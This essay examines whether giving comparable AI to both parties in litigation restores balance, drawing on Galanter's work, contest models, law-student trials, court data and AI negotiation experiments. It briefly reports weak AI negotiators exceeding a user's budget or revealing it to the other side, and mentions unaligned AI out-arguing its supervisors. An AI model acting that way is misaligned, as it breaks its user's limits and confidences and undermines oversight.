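# Whether giving AI assistance to both sides restores balance in adversarial proceedings

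## The claim that AI on both sides restores the balance

In an adversarial process, opposing parties gather the evidence and make the arguments, and a neutral person decides. Trials in England and the United States work this way, and so do many hearings before regulators, where a company applies for a licence or a price increase and objectors challenge its figures. The process works badly when one party is far more capable than the other, and very capable AI could widen such mismatches. One reply, the parity argument, is that capability gaps stop mattering once every party, court and regulator has comparable AI. To be comparable, the AI systems must have similar underlying models, computing time for the task, tools and data.

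A small dispute shows how the adversarial process is meant to work. An injured claimant wants $100,000 from an insurer, which disputes both the cause of the injury and the sum. The judge who will decide the case did not see the accident and will not investigate it. The claimant has good reason to produce a scan that shows a fresh fracture, but no reason to mention an old back complaint. The insurer has a reason to find that complaint. The process does not depend on either side being honest or public-spirited, because each has a financial interest in exposing the other. The judge therefore hears facts that no neutral official would have looked for, and a party that expects exposure has less reason to bluff.

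Both benefits depend on an opponent who can find the flaw. If the claimant cannot follow the insurer's engineering report on the collision, an error in it goes unchallenged, and the insurer has less reason to be careful next time. *Force Multiplier?* (Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, 2026) states that the justice system assumes lawyers and judges are similar enough in their ability to understand and evaluate information for adversarial testing to work.

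### Why the process needs roughly equal parties

The classic account of imbalance between litigants is *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter, which sorts litigants by how often they go to court. A repeat player litigates the same kind of case many times, has little at stake in any one of them, and can plan for the long run. A one-shotter rarely goes to court, and has a claim that is either very large relative to his means or too small to be worth the cost of pursuing. One of Galanter's examples is an injury victim against an insurance company. He treated the two types as ends of a continuum and called his conjectures speculative.

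Marc Galanter listed nine advantages that repeat players, such as insurers, have in litigation. An insurer writes the contract and keeps its records with the next dispute in mind. It has specialists available and low start-up costs for each case. Its staff know the court's staff. It has a reputation as a hard bargainer to maintain, which makes its threats believable. It can risk losing some cases to gain more across many. The other four advantages concern the rules. The insurer can lobby for favourable rules, and it can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. It can also judge which rule changes will matter in practice and spend money to make sure the favourable ones take effect.

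Better advice does not remove the insurer's advantage in being able to play the odds. Suppose the insurer faces 1,000 independent claims, each with an even chance of ending in $100,000 or nothing. It expects to pay $50 million in total, with a standard deviation of about $1.6 million, or 3 percent. For a single claimant, the expected value and the standard deviation are both $50,000. She might sensibly accept $35,000 to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and the insurer can bargain with that in mind. An excellent adviser, human or machine, might well tell her to take it.

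Galanter also asked what happens when both sides have lawyers, which is the closest earlier test of the parity argument. He cited research in which car-accident claimants with lawyers recovered money more often, and in larger amounts, than those without. But he doubted that lawyers made the contest equal. Repeat players tend to get better legal services because they buy them in bulk, more continuously and at higher rates. The specialists who served one-shotters had lower standing in the profession and trouble finding clients, since professional rules restricted advertising. Those rules also barred them from sacrificing one client's case to help another client, a trade that an insurer's lawyer can make freely because all the cases belong to the same client.

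Scholars dispute how much of this advantage comes from repeat play. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, American trial-court studies generally find that governments do better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. That ranking fits Galanter's account, but differences in money alone could also produce it. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's article and the research it inspired, objects that nobody had yet shown repeat play to be important in litigation. The dispute matters to the parity argument because cheap AI could erode a good part of the advantage if it is mostly purchased skill, but would do much less if the advantage comes from having many similar claims.

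### What the law means by equality

Under European human-rights law, a fair trial requires "equality of arms." In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights said that a state need not secure total equality between the parties, but each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a "substantial disadvantage" against its opponent. Whether someone needs legal aid to have that opportunity depends on what is at stake, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well the person can manage alone. A state may also meet the standard in other ways, such as by simplifying the procedure.

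McDonald's sued Helen Steel, a part-time bar worker who earned about £65 a week, and David Morris, an unwaged single parent, over a leaflet attacking the company. English law offered no legal aid for defamation, so they represented themselves for most of the case. The trial took 313 court days, with 130 witnesses giving oral evidence and about 40,000 pages of documents. The defendants raised about £40,000 in donations. The British government's own submission included an estimate that McDonald's had spent more than £10 million, or 250 times as much.

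The defendants proved some of the leaflet's claims. Volunteer lawyers drafted their first pleadings and appeared at some hearings, the trial judge reworded their questions to witnesses, and the Court of Appeal did its own legal research to supplement their arguments. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found a violation of the right to a fair trial. It held that in a case this complex, none of that help could replace "competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer". It contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a well-educated journalist, with one main allegation to prove in a trial of a little over two weeks, had not needed legal aid.

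This is mostly encouraging for the parity argument, because a good AI system is meant to provide sustained, competent help, and the legal test does not require the weaker party to match the stronger one in everything. But Steel and Morris also complained that they lacked money for photocopying and for finding and paying witnesses. McDonald's had hired seven private investigators, who attended more than forty meetings of the defendants' campaign group, and it used some of their evidence at trial. A language model could have organised the 40,000 pages but could not have gathered evidence by attending meetings.

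### The worry and the reply

AI could routinely produce mismatches of this size, favouring whoever has the best system. An AI that argues better than any human advocate could win cases its user ought to lose. It could hide a real weakness behind plausible analysis, or raise more points than an opponent has time to check. Artigliere and colleagues call AI a force multiplier because it amplifies existing skill but also magnifies errors when nobody verifies the output. A more distant worry is that AI systems could pursue aims of their own and out-argue the people who are supposed to supervise them.

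According to the parity argument, the defence can use the same technology. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) describes, and rejects, an optimistic legal version of this argument, in which legal technology is a "great leveler". Supporters of this view expect small firms and solo lawyers to take on better-financed opponents, legal services to become cheap enough for people who now go without, and people who still have no lawyer to arrive better informed, perhaps with more leverage. Engstrom agrees that some tools will help both sides, but thinks the most powerful will favour repeat players, who have confidential settlement data that claimants lack.

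There is an imbalance to correct. Engstrom reports that plaintiffs won 70 percent of the civil cases that went to judgment in American federal courts in 1985, and about 40 percent or fewer in recent decades. He offers several possible causes, including a different mix of cases and less favourable law, so the fall does not measure the power of repeat players. Still, the argument is strong in one respect, because a claimant who has no help today has more to gain from a competent AI than an insurer that already employs good lawyers. It also does not require anyone to trust the AI systems, since each one works against the other. Artigliere and colleagues, despite their warnings, think that AI can narrow the divide in competence if education, supervision and institutional design support it.

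In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave the idea its most general form. The name comes from a proof about two-player games in which both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move, then act as though he were second and follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The proof depends on symmetry and does not show how to play.

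Christiano's version concerns influence over the long-run future. He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with people's) could use to gain such influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. If unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. Each group should then end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together with 99 percent. The corresponding claim in a courtroom is that a comparable AI can do for the claimant whatever the insurer's AI can do for the insurer.

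In the discussion under the post, he described this as something one might assume for the sake of an argument, and he named ways it could fail. Unaligned AI might care more about the long term than people do, which could give it a one-time advantage. People might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Even if researchers learn how to align AI, plenty of people might build something else.

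Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, raised the further problem that people may be unable to understand, and therefore copy, a subtle strategy. An AI that defers to its user's mistakes will also do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano answered that the AI he had in mind would do what its user would want on reflection, including gathering resources whose value the user cannot see. Dai suspected him of using a narrow sense of "preferences" when arguing that such an AI is safe and a much broader one when arguing that it can compete. The same difficulty arises for a claimant who tells her AI to "win" when she needs a quick settlement that covers her medical bills.

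The analogy also fails because strategy-stealing, if it works, gives each group a fair share of influence, whereas a court is supposed to give the whole judgment to whichever side is right. If two advocates are equally persuasive and the judge cannot follow either of them, the claimant could have an even chance of winning whatever the merits of her claim.

### Five premises

So the parity argument needs more than equal advocates. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

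1. Comparable AI is available to all. The claimant, the insurer and the judge can each get it, with similar computing time, tools and data.
2. Equal AI makes the parties about equally effective. Once both have it, the insurer's experience and money no longer give it a large advantage.
3. Each side's AI catches what the other's gets wrong. If the insurer's AI misreads a scan, the claimant's AI notices.
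4. The decision-maker can tell when that has happened. The judge can distinguish a real correction from a confident but mistaken objection.
5. The institution can handle the volume. The court can still give this dispute proper attention when every other claimant and insurer has the same help.

These premises can fail separately. Both sides might have excellent AI systems that misread the scan in the same way. Or the claimant's AI might explain the error correctly, and the judge might still believe the insurer. Researchers have begun to study this second possibility in experiments with AI debaters. Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, expect legal technology to change litigation by shifting the distribution of costs and information, and to unsettle some basic procedural rules. If they are right, a court that adds AI to both sides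 cannot expect the rest of the process to stay the same.

### Three different gaps

Claims about "restoring balance" tend to conflate three gaps in capability. The most familiar is between the claimant and the insurer. Closing it creates parity between the sides, meaning that both can investigate and argue roughly equally well. Galanter described this gap, and legal aid addresses it.

Another gap lies between the parties and the judge. There is parity with the decision-maker when the judge can follow and test what the parties put forward. Giving the parties equal help does not close this gap and may widen it, since both can now submit longer and more technical cases. The problem existed before AI. In the McDonald's case, the English courts ruled that a judge should sit without a jury because the trial would involve prolonged examination of documents and of expert witnesses on complicated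 scientific matters. A first-rate legal team for Steel and Morris would not have made the science easier for jurors.

The last gap is between each party (the principal, in legal terms) and the AI acting on its behalf. Galanter noted that an injury lawyer who repeatedly negotiates with the same insurers may have reasons not to push one client's case as far as it could go. An AI might have no such interests and still give advice that its user cannot check. If it recommends settling the $100,000 claim for $60,000, the claimant has to decide whether that reflects the evidence, a mistake about the law, or a poor guess at what she wants. Unlike the insurer's claims department, which has seen thousands of settlements, she has none to compare it with.

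## What equal help does to the odds, the cost and the volume of a dispute

If the claimant and the insurer both get the same AI, whether their dispute becomes fairer or cheaper depends on how the AI changes the cost of legal work for each of them. Economists study such disputes with contest models, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to the other's. Applying the simplest of these models to the $100,000 injury claim gives some unexpected results.

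### A contest over $100,000

In the model, the insurer does e₁ units of work and the claimant does e₂. A unit is any fixed amount of useful work, such as reading and summarising one page of medical records. The insurer's chance of winning is its share of the total, e₁/(e₁+e₂). If a unit costs the insurer c₁ and the sum at stake is V, the insurer chooses e₁ to maximise its expected gain less its costs:

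V·e₁/(e₁+e₂) − c₁e₁

The insurer should keep working until one more unit of work costs as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives V·e₂/(e₁+e₂)² = c₁, and the same step for the claimant gives V·e₁/(e₁+e₂)² = c₂. Dividing the two equations gives e₂/e₁ = c₁/c₂, so c₁e₁ = c₂e₂. Both sides spend the same amount, but the side with the lower unit cost gets more work for it. The insurer wins with probability c₂/(c₁+c₂), and each side spends V·c₁c₂/(c₁+c₂)².

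Suppose a unit of work costs the insurer $1 and the claimant $4, because she has to pay someone to learn what the insurer's staff already know. Each side spends $16,000, which buys the insurer 16,000 units and the claimant 4,000, and the insurer wins 80 percent of the time.

These figures also limit what the two might settle for. A trial is worth $20,000 to the claimant on average, less her $16,000 in costs, so she does better to accept anything above $4,000. The insurer expects to pay out $20,000 and spend $16,000, so it does better to offer anything up to $36,000. (This assumes that both care only about the average result, which is generous to the claimant, who has just one case.) Here is what happens when AI changes the costs:

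| Cost per unit (insurer / claimant) | Insurer wins | Each side spends | Total work | Settlements better than trial for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 / $4 (no AI) | 80% | $16,000 | 1× | $4,000 to $36,000 |
| $0.10 / $0.40 (both fall tenfold) | 80% | $16,000 | 10× | $4,000 to $36,000 |
| $0.10 / $0.10 (costs become equal) | 50% | $25,000 | 25× | $25,000 to $75,000 |
| $0.10 / $0.80 (insurer gains more) | 89% | $9,900 | 5.6× | $1,200 to $21,000 |

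If AI makes both sides ten times as productive, the claimant's odds and spending stay the same, but the court receives ten times as much material. If the same work instead costs both sides the same amount, a trial is worth $25,000 to her rather than $4,000. The dispute also becomes more expensive, because extra work is worth most when the contest is close. If the cost of work falls tenfold for the insurer but only fivefold for her, she is worse off than she was without AI.

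The model does not yet account for who is right. Suppose that the fracture is real and the scan shows it, so that one unit of the claimant's work persuades the judge as much as three units of the insurer's. At the original costs, she still wins only 43 percent of the time, and a tenfold fall in both sides' costs does not change that figure. When the two sides' costs are equal, she wins 75 percent of the time, which is the share that the evidence alone would give her. This is the best case for the parity argument, and it requires a judge who responds to the evidence.

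### Multiplying strength or adding a floor

In the table, AI multiplies what each side can already do, but it might instead give each side the same fixed amount of competent help. If the insurer's effort is 80 and the claimant's is 20, adding 100 to each raises them to 180 and 120, and the odds move from 80:20 to 60:40. Doubling both efforts would have left the odds at 80:20.

That calculation assumes that neither side cuts back its own work, but in the contest model both would. In the earlier example, the insurer did 16,000 units of work and the claimant 4,000. If each receives 4,000 free units, each does 4,000 fewer of its own and the odds return to 80:20, although the claimant saves $16,000 and the insurer only $4,000. Free help starts to change the odds once it exceeds what the weaker side would have done anyway. With 20,000 free units each, the claimant stops paying for work, while the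 insurer still pays for a little and wins 55 percent of the time.

Whether AI restores balance therefore depends on whether it mostly amplifies the strengths each side already has or mostly gives both sides a minimum level of ability, and on how high that minimum is. A chatbot that explains a court form helps provide that minimum, while a system that searches an insurer's past settlements for patterns amplifies the insurer's existing advantage, because the claimant has no such records.

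### Why cheaper legal work may not make disputes cheaper

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes the pessimistic argument. It separates the inputs of legal work (hours, talent, tools) from its outputs (motions, briefs, contracts) and its outcomes (a dispute resolved, a right protected). Clients pay for outcomes, and in litigation the outcome often depends on how good a client's lawyers are relative to the other side's. If both sides become more productive, "the competitive equilibrium simply shifts upward", and the same settlement takes more and better work to reach. The second row of the table is a numerical version of this claim.

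Curl and colleagues' historical example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which the parties must hand over relevant documents. One side can ask for far too much to run up the other's costs, and the other can bury the useful pages among thousands of useless ones. Digital search made each document cheaper to review, but there were also many more documents, which can cancel the saving. Average litigation costs per Fortune 200 company, in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is too thin for firm causal claims, and these totals could also reflect more or larger cases.

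In the simple contest model, work helps a party only by improving its chance of winning. In a real dispute, a party can also gain by making its opponent work. Curl and colleagues cite a standard result in the economics of litigation, that the side facing higher costs settles on worse terms. If an insurer's AI produces 200 plausible questions about a claimant's medical history, the claimant or her AI has to answer them, even though they may never persuade a judge.

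Curl and colleagues accept that an arms race may sometimes produce better arguments, which help courts reach the right answer, but they doubt that this benefit always exceeds the cost. Their argument does not apply to legal work without an opponent, such as planning an estate. It also concerns what happens by default. They treat limits on judges' time and on who may give legal advice as separate obstacles, and they think reform could change the result.

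Recent figures from law firms fit part of this account. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that revenue at the largest American firms grew 13 percent in 2025 while billable hours stayed nearly flat, so top lawyers had not become cheaper even though legal tasks had. But the paper proposes a different mechanism, in which AI helps lower-priced firms win the clients who care most about price, and the expensive firms keep the clients who care least and can charge them more. Flat hours are hard to reconcile with an arms race in lawyers' time, though lawyers may be filing more for each hour they bill. The paper also notes that much of this movement of work between firms began before generative AI.

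### The case for the first increment

The arms-race argument assumes that both sides are already fighting, but many people are not. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70 percent of defendants in American debt-collection suits lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the suits lack merit and responding is not complicated. Arbel (2025) observes in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that individuals never pursue most of their legal claims, because getting help is too hard or expensive.

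The first increment of help matters most for such people, and the contest formula gives the same result. A person who does nothing has no chance against an opponent whose effort stays at 80 units. Her first 20 units of work give her a 20 percent chance of winning, the next 20 add 13 points, and the 20 after that add about 10. The insurer, already at 80, gains much less from the same increment. A debt-collection defendant may gain even more than she does, since a short answer to the court can prevent an automatic loss.

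But the collector may have the same tools. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* refers to evidence from state courts that corporate filers already use AI, particularly in debt collection. If AI doubles the number of suits and halves the share of defendants who default, as many people lose by default as before.

An increase in people going to court alone also doesn't mean that more people are better off. Zhang and colleagues model someone with a legal problem who can hire a lawyer, represent herself, or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $15,000 and wins half the time, while representing herself takes effort she values at $5,000 and wins one time in five. She will then represent herself if her claim is worth between $25,000 and about $33,000, drop smaller claims, and hire a lawyer for larger ones. If AI halves the effort, she will represent herself for claims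 between $12,500 and about $42,000.

The parity argument concerns the people at the bottom of the new range, because they would otherwise have got nothing. Those at the top would have hired a lawyer, and now save the fee but accept a 20 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent. Both groups appear in court statistics as additional self-represented litigants (parties without a lawyer).

### Trials with law students

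Several experiments bear on whether AI helps weaker or stronger users more. Early ones used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, compared students' performance on law school exams with and without GPT-4. It helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained a great deal, while those at the top did worse with it.

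*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which law students completed realistic legal tasks and graders marked the work without knowing who had used AI. AI improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, with the largest gains among the least skilled. It made students much faster, and saved them roughly the same amount of time whatever their starting speed. In a contest, equal time savings may widen the relative gap between the two sides. If one lawyer needs four hours for a task and another needs eight, and AI saves each of them two, the slower lawyer goes from taking twice as long to taking three times as long.

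Newer tools improved quality as well. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal research product that bases its answers on retrieved legal sources. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool, and the work done with AI was better in four of the six tasks. Productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent in five of them. The gains were especially large on complex tasks, such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. These tasks are part of adversarial work, so a well-funded party would want the help as much as a poor one.

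The most recent trial again found larger benefits for weaker work. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz with about 100 law students. Students who used AI to summarise a set of legal materials did so 50 to 70 percent better than the others. They also did better at the next task, applying the law to a client's problem, which everyone did without AI. Everyone then used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

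These trials suggest that AI helps weaker writers more than stronger ones, at least in the quality of a single piece of writing. I would not assume the same holds in court, and the decline among the strongest writers is the finding least likely to carry over. An experienced insurance lawyer can discard a revision that makes a draft worse, and over many cases the firm will learn which tasks to give to the AI. The trials also compared people with similar training who were working from the same materials, whereas an insurer and a claimant differ in much more than writing ability.

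Nor did any of these students face an opponent. The graders measured how good the work was, whereas the contest model needs to know how much better it was than the other side's. A claimant without legal training would also find it harder than a law student to notice a bad suggestion. The models in the published trials are now old, and current ones probably provide a higher floor, but they still struggle with long pieces of legal work. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of multi-step legal work. (They work for micro1, a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, though this one came from elsewhere.)

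### What has happened in the courts

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11 percent for almost two decades, then rose from 11.4 percent in fiscal year 2023 to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of cases with a lawyer on each side did not fall, which suggests that many of the additional self-represented litigants would otherwise have stayed out of court. However, some people may have dropped their lawyers while other litigants with lawyers took their place.

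Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of cases people filed without a lawyer roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Filings rose steeply in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where filing largely involves giving a clear account of the facts, and almost not at all in patent and securities cases.

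The courts also had more to deal with in each case. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record filings, orders and scheduled events. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of that increase came from the number of cases, since entries per case rose by only 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3. Where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose by 23 percent.

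This resembles the upward shift that Curl and colleagues predict, and Shah and Levy themselves raise the possibility of an arms race. It is far from the tenfold increase in the worked example. But an entry may be a one-line order or a 50-page motion, so the count is a poor measure of how much there is to read. The count also combines entries from the plaintiff, the defendant and the court, whereas a test of parity would need to distinguish three extra motions by a self-represented plaintiff from three extra filed in reply by a corporate defendant.

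#### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy call their paper descriptive and claim no causal effect, because everyone gained access to the chatbots at about the same time. They also looked for AI directly by running a commercial detector on 200 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that researchers had not validated this detector on legal text. The single flag among the 800 older complaints partly addresses that objection because it suggests that false alarms are rare, although the sample contained relatively few complaints from people without lawyers.

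Georgetown Law's other objections are stronger. Household debt was rising, and people who cannot pay their debts cannot afford lawyers. In 2025, the year of the largest jump in filings, the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving people to bring such cases themselves.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a causal test by comparing ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, while a change in a court's procedures or record-keeping should affect both groups. The self-represented share of ordinary cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to that of prisoners' petitions by 2025, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. About 90 percent of prisoners' petitions already came from people without lawyers, so that share had little room to rise.

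This design rules out many local explanations, but not Georgetown Law's, because debt and weaker federal enforcement also affect people outside prison far more than people inside. Timing can't separate the two explanations, because most of the estimated effect appeared in 2025, when enforcement fell and use of ChatGPT roughly tripled. California's small-claims courts provide better evidence. They do not allow lawyers and use a one-page form, so AI can save little drafting, and filings there did not rise. If financial hardship were the main cause, I would expect some increase. I think AI probably accounts for a good part of the growth in federal cases, but nobody has shown how much.

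#### Did it help the people who used it?

Outcomes changed little. Shah and Levy found that self-represented litigants won less than 1 percent of cases that ended within 180 days, both before and after AI arrived. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent of these cases, dismissals rose from 60 to 63 percent, and losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Georgetown Law sees the fall in losses as a sign that AI may be helping. But a dismissal is usually bad for a plaintiff too, and losses and dismissals together fell by only 3 points. The number of settlements within 180 days grew more, from about 390 a quarter to more than 900.

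*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and some other statutory cases for features common in AI writing, such as certain words and sentences of similar length. Among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release that did not use a court's template, the high-scoring ones cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the rest. Courts nevertheless dismissed 61.1 percent of the high-scoring complaints, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints were no more likely to win judgments, though very few cases got that far.

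This does not mean that AI made the complaints worse, because the score measures style and some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly. People with weak claims may also be more likely to need a chatbot's encouragement to sue, and many recent cases are still open. The result is still a reason for caution about the student trials, where better-looking work earned better marks. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes "access to drafting" from effective access, which means getting past a court's early screening and obtaining a meaningful result. He also notes that being heard has some value even for a person who loses.

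State courts matter more than federal ones for most people, but evidence from them is only beginning to appear. Stanford University researchers found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the civil suits filed in 2026 in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The researchers had to adapt their method because ordinary AI detectors handle legal vocabulary and standard wording badly, and they expect detection to become harder. The figure excludes debt-collection suits, where the argument about the first increment is strongest. It also measures only AI use in writing new lawsuits, so it misses defendants who would once have defaulted but now use AI to respond.

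In the contest model, if AI cut only the weaker party's costs tenfold, from $4 to $0.40 a unit, she would win 71 percent of the time against an opponent still paying $1. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court have seen no comparable gain. Their opponents may also have become more productive, which would fit the rise in docket entries where both sides have lawyers. AI may also have improved each plaintiff's chances while drawing in people with weaker claims, leaving the average about the same. Or plaintiffs may have lost mainly because they lacked evidence or had no claim under the law, which help with drafting would not fix. Court totals cannot separate these explanations, but a randomized experiment could if it offered AI help to one side, both sides or neither in similar disputes and followed the cases to their outcomes.

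## Unequal access to the strongest models

Such an experiment would have to define what it means to give both sides the same AI. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways access to AI agents can be unequal. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task with little supervision, often by using other software. Availability means whether a person can use an agent at all. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, tools and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Quantity means how many agents the person can run. The parity argument holds only if the parties are close on all three.

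A claimant with a free chatbot may still lack an agent that can go through her medical records, look up cases and keep track of deadlines, because someone first has to connect the model to other software. In October 2025, Sharp and colleagues thought that this still took expertise and that only a handful of providers offered what was needed. Agents have improved since then, but websites can block them. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that American law gives online platforms almost unlimited discretion to block a user's agent, and that platforms often do so in secret. A claimant's agent might therefore fail to download records that she could have downloaded herself.

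### The same model in different amounts

Two parties can also use the same AI model and get very different amounts of work from it. Suppose a unit of work costs both the claimant and the insurer $0.10. In the contest model, if both had enough money, each would spend $25,000 and they would have equal chances of winning. But the claimant has only $2,000, which buys 20,000 units. The insurer then does best by spending about $12,100, about half of what it would spend against an opponent with enough money. That buys it about 121,000 units, and it wins 86 percent of the time.

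The insurer could use the extra units to run many copies of the model at once. One might search the medical records for earlier injuries while others draft arguments, criticise each other's drafts and keep the best. Sharp and colleagues expect such "swarms" to be too expensive for many individuals and small organisations. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings might advance the claimant the money, as some already do to pay for expert witnesses.

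The calculation probably exaggerates the insurer's advantage, because it counts all extra work as equally useful. A tenth reading of a medical file rarely turns up anything new. Sharp and colleagues think diminishing returns and falling prices could make "good enough" agents widely available, even if better ones remain expensive. They also point out that people with identical agents can get different results because some use them more skilfully.

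### A market where some agents were weaker

The best evidence on differences in model quality comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the experiment with its own staff in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their AI agents to bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

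The agents traded in four parallel markets. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know how the markets differed. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees afterwards handed over the goods their agents had sold in it. Agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

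Opus got better prices than Haiku, selling the same item for $2.68 more and paying $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. That $5.55 difference probably overstates the effect of the weaker buyer, because the two groups of deals involved different sets of goods. The estimate that accounts for this is $2.45.

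People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. With so few people, that split could be due to chance, but there could also be a modest preference for Opus. These participants could compare results from all four markets, whereas a claimant sees one settlement and never learns what a better model would have obtained.

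Random assignment makes the advantage fairly convincing within this market, although Opus may have gained partly by finding better trading partners. It is harder to say how far the result extends. The participants were volunteers at Anthropic, which sells the stronger model and benefits if people believe it is worth paying for. They were trading spare belongings with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice because he did not want to seem like a haggler. Anthropic says the market was not especially competitive or adversarial.

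### Other tests of AI negotiators

Earlier simulations had similar results. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. In a separate test with six sizes of one model, the larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Against a buyer using DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, sellers using a weak model took in 9.5 percent less on average than a seller using DeepSeek-R1 did. Buyers using a weak model paid about 2 percent more.

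Some of the weak models also ignored their instructions. One small model accepted prices above its user's budget about 12 percent of the time. Others revealed their budget when the seller asked, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. In a legal dispute, an agent would make the same mistake by revealing the lowest settlement its client would accept. These models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer of these errors.

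Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models and found that capability was only part of the explanation. In their experiment, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, it got 52 percent of the gains from the deal. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini got 35 percent as the buyer.

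The choice of provider also mattered. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro negotiated with GPT-5.2, it took 54 percent of the gains as the buyer and 57 percent as the seller. Yet the two models have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A court could therefore give both parties models of similar general ability and still leave one party with a better negotiator.

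Liang and Xu put more weight on a different example. They describe Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27 percent of the gains against the other two companies' best models. This is weaker evidence that the provider can outweigh capability, because Epoch AI's index puts Qwen3-Max about nine points below the other two. (The estimate for Qwen3-Max has a wide margin of error.)

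Patience mattered more than the provider or the model's capability. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side if they kept bargaining. In the contests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67 percent of the gains when the deal lost value faster for the seller, and about 26 percent when it lost value faster for the buyer. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer produced faster agreements but did not change how it split the gains with a copy of itself.

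### From selling a bicycle to settling a claim

Settlement talks resemble these experiments because the two sides bargain over where to settle within the range that both prefer to a trial. The result on patience also fits what Galanter wrote about repeat players. A claimant with medical bills needs the money soon, while an insurer can wait, and giving them the same AI does not change that. The claimant could tell her agent to bargain as if she had plenty of time, but the insurer might not believe that she did. Liang and Xu's agents did not face this problem because each agent's instructions stated how patient the other was.

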